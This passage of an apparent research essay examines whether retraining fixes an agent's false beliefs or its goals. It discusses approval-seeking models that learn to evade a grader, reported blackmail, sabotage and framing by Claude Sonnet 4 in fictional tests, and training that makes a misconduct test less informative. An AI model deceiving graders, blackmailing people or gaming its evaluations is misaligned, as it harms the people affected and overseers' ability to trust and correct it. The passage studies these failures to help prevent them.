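In all these experiments, the agents trained under the changed conditions from the start, so the results show how to prevent goal misgeneralization but not how retraining changes an agent that already has the problem. Suppose Ada retrains her finished agent with coins in different places until it reliably fetches them. She may have corrected a false assumption about where coins are, or given the agent a new goal. On Millikan's theory, the agent's target signal already meant "coin there", so retraining made the signal more accurate. On Fodor's theory, the signal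 probably meant "end of the level", so retraining changed what it meant.

How the agent improves during retraining could provide some evidence. If it already wanted coins and had only one false assumption about them, a few examples might be enough to correct it, and it should then chase coins in kinds of levels that the retraining left out. If it had to acquire a new goal, it might acquire another proxy. If all the coins in the retraining levels were on the ground, for example, it might learn to run to yellow things on the ground and ignore a coin on a ledge. But slow improvement wouldn't show that it had never wanted coins, because if nothing in its network responds to coins, it has to learn to detect them on either reading.

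Ada doesn't need to know which reading is right if she will use the agent only in levels like the retraining ones and has tested it on plenty of them. The answer matters more if she wants to predict what the agent will do elsewhere or avoid retraining it, since an agent that lacks only information may just need a better map.

Telling the readings apart matters most when training corrects an agent's beliefs but leaves an unintended goal in place. Højmark and colleagues worry about this happening in models whose goal is the grader's approval. If developers penalize such a model for lying, it may learn only that the grader punishes lies in that setting. Its representation of the grader is then more accurate, but its goal is the same. More varied training may not help, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences can get as much reward as one with the intended goal. For the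 same reason, there might be little regret for minimax-regret training to reduce.

Ada might be able to repair the coin agent just by making its representation of the coin more accurate. But if a model seeks approval, a more accurate representation of the grader could make the unintended goal harder to detect.

### Which training carried over to new situations

Developers can check how broadly a repair works by testing the model in situations unlike those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4, which in fictional tests sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They first generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the unethical option, which reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also included reasoning about the model's ethics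 and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

They got the same improvement from a much smaller and quite different set of conversations, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the model advised them. This set had 3 million tokens (short pieces of text), while the set of test-like scenarios had about 85 million. The model trained on the smaller set also had the best overall score for misconduct on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the advice mattered. Claude had rewritten each answer before the final training to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate of misconduct was 19%.

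Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can make the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in a blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenarios like the test.

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the original failure partly resembles the misrepresentation reading. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and had not covered tool use. They think Claude therefore mistook the test for the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI to behave in one. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Stories about AIs behaving well may have corrected its expectations, but they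 may also have changed what it wanted, and either change could explain a lower rate of blackmail.

The effects of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at making the models harmless. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training also helped a little, although the model never needed the tools. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in environments that encourage this.
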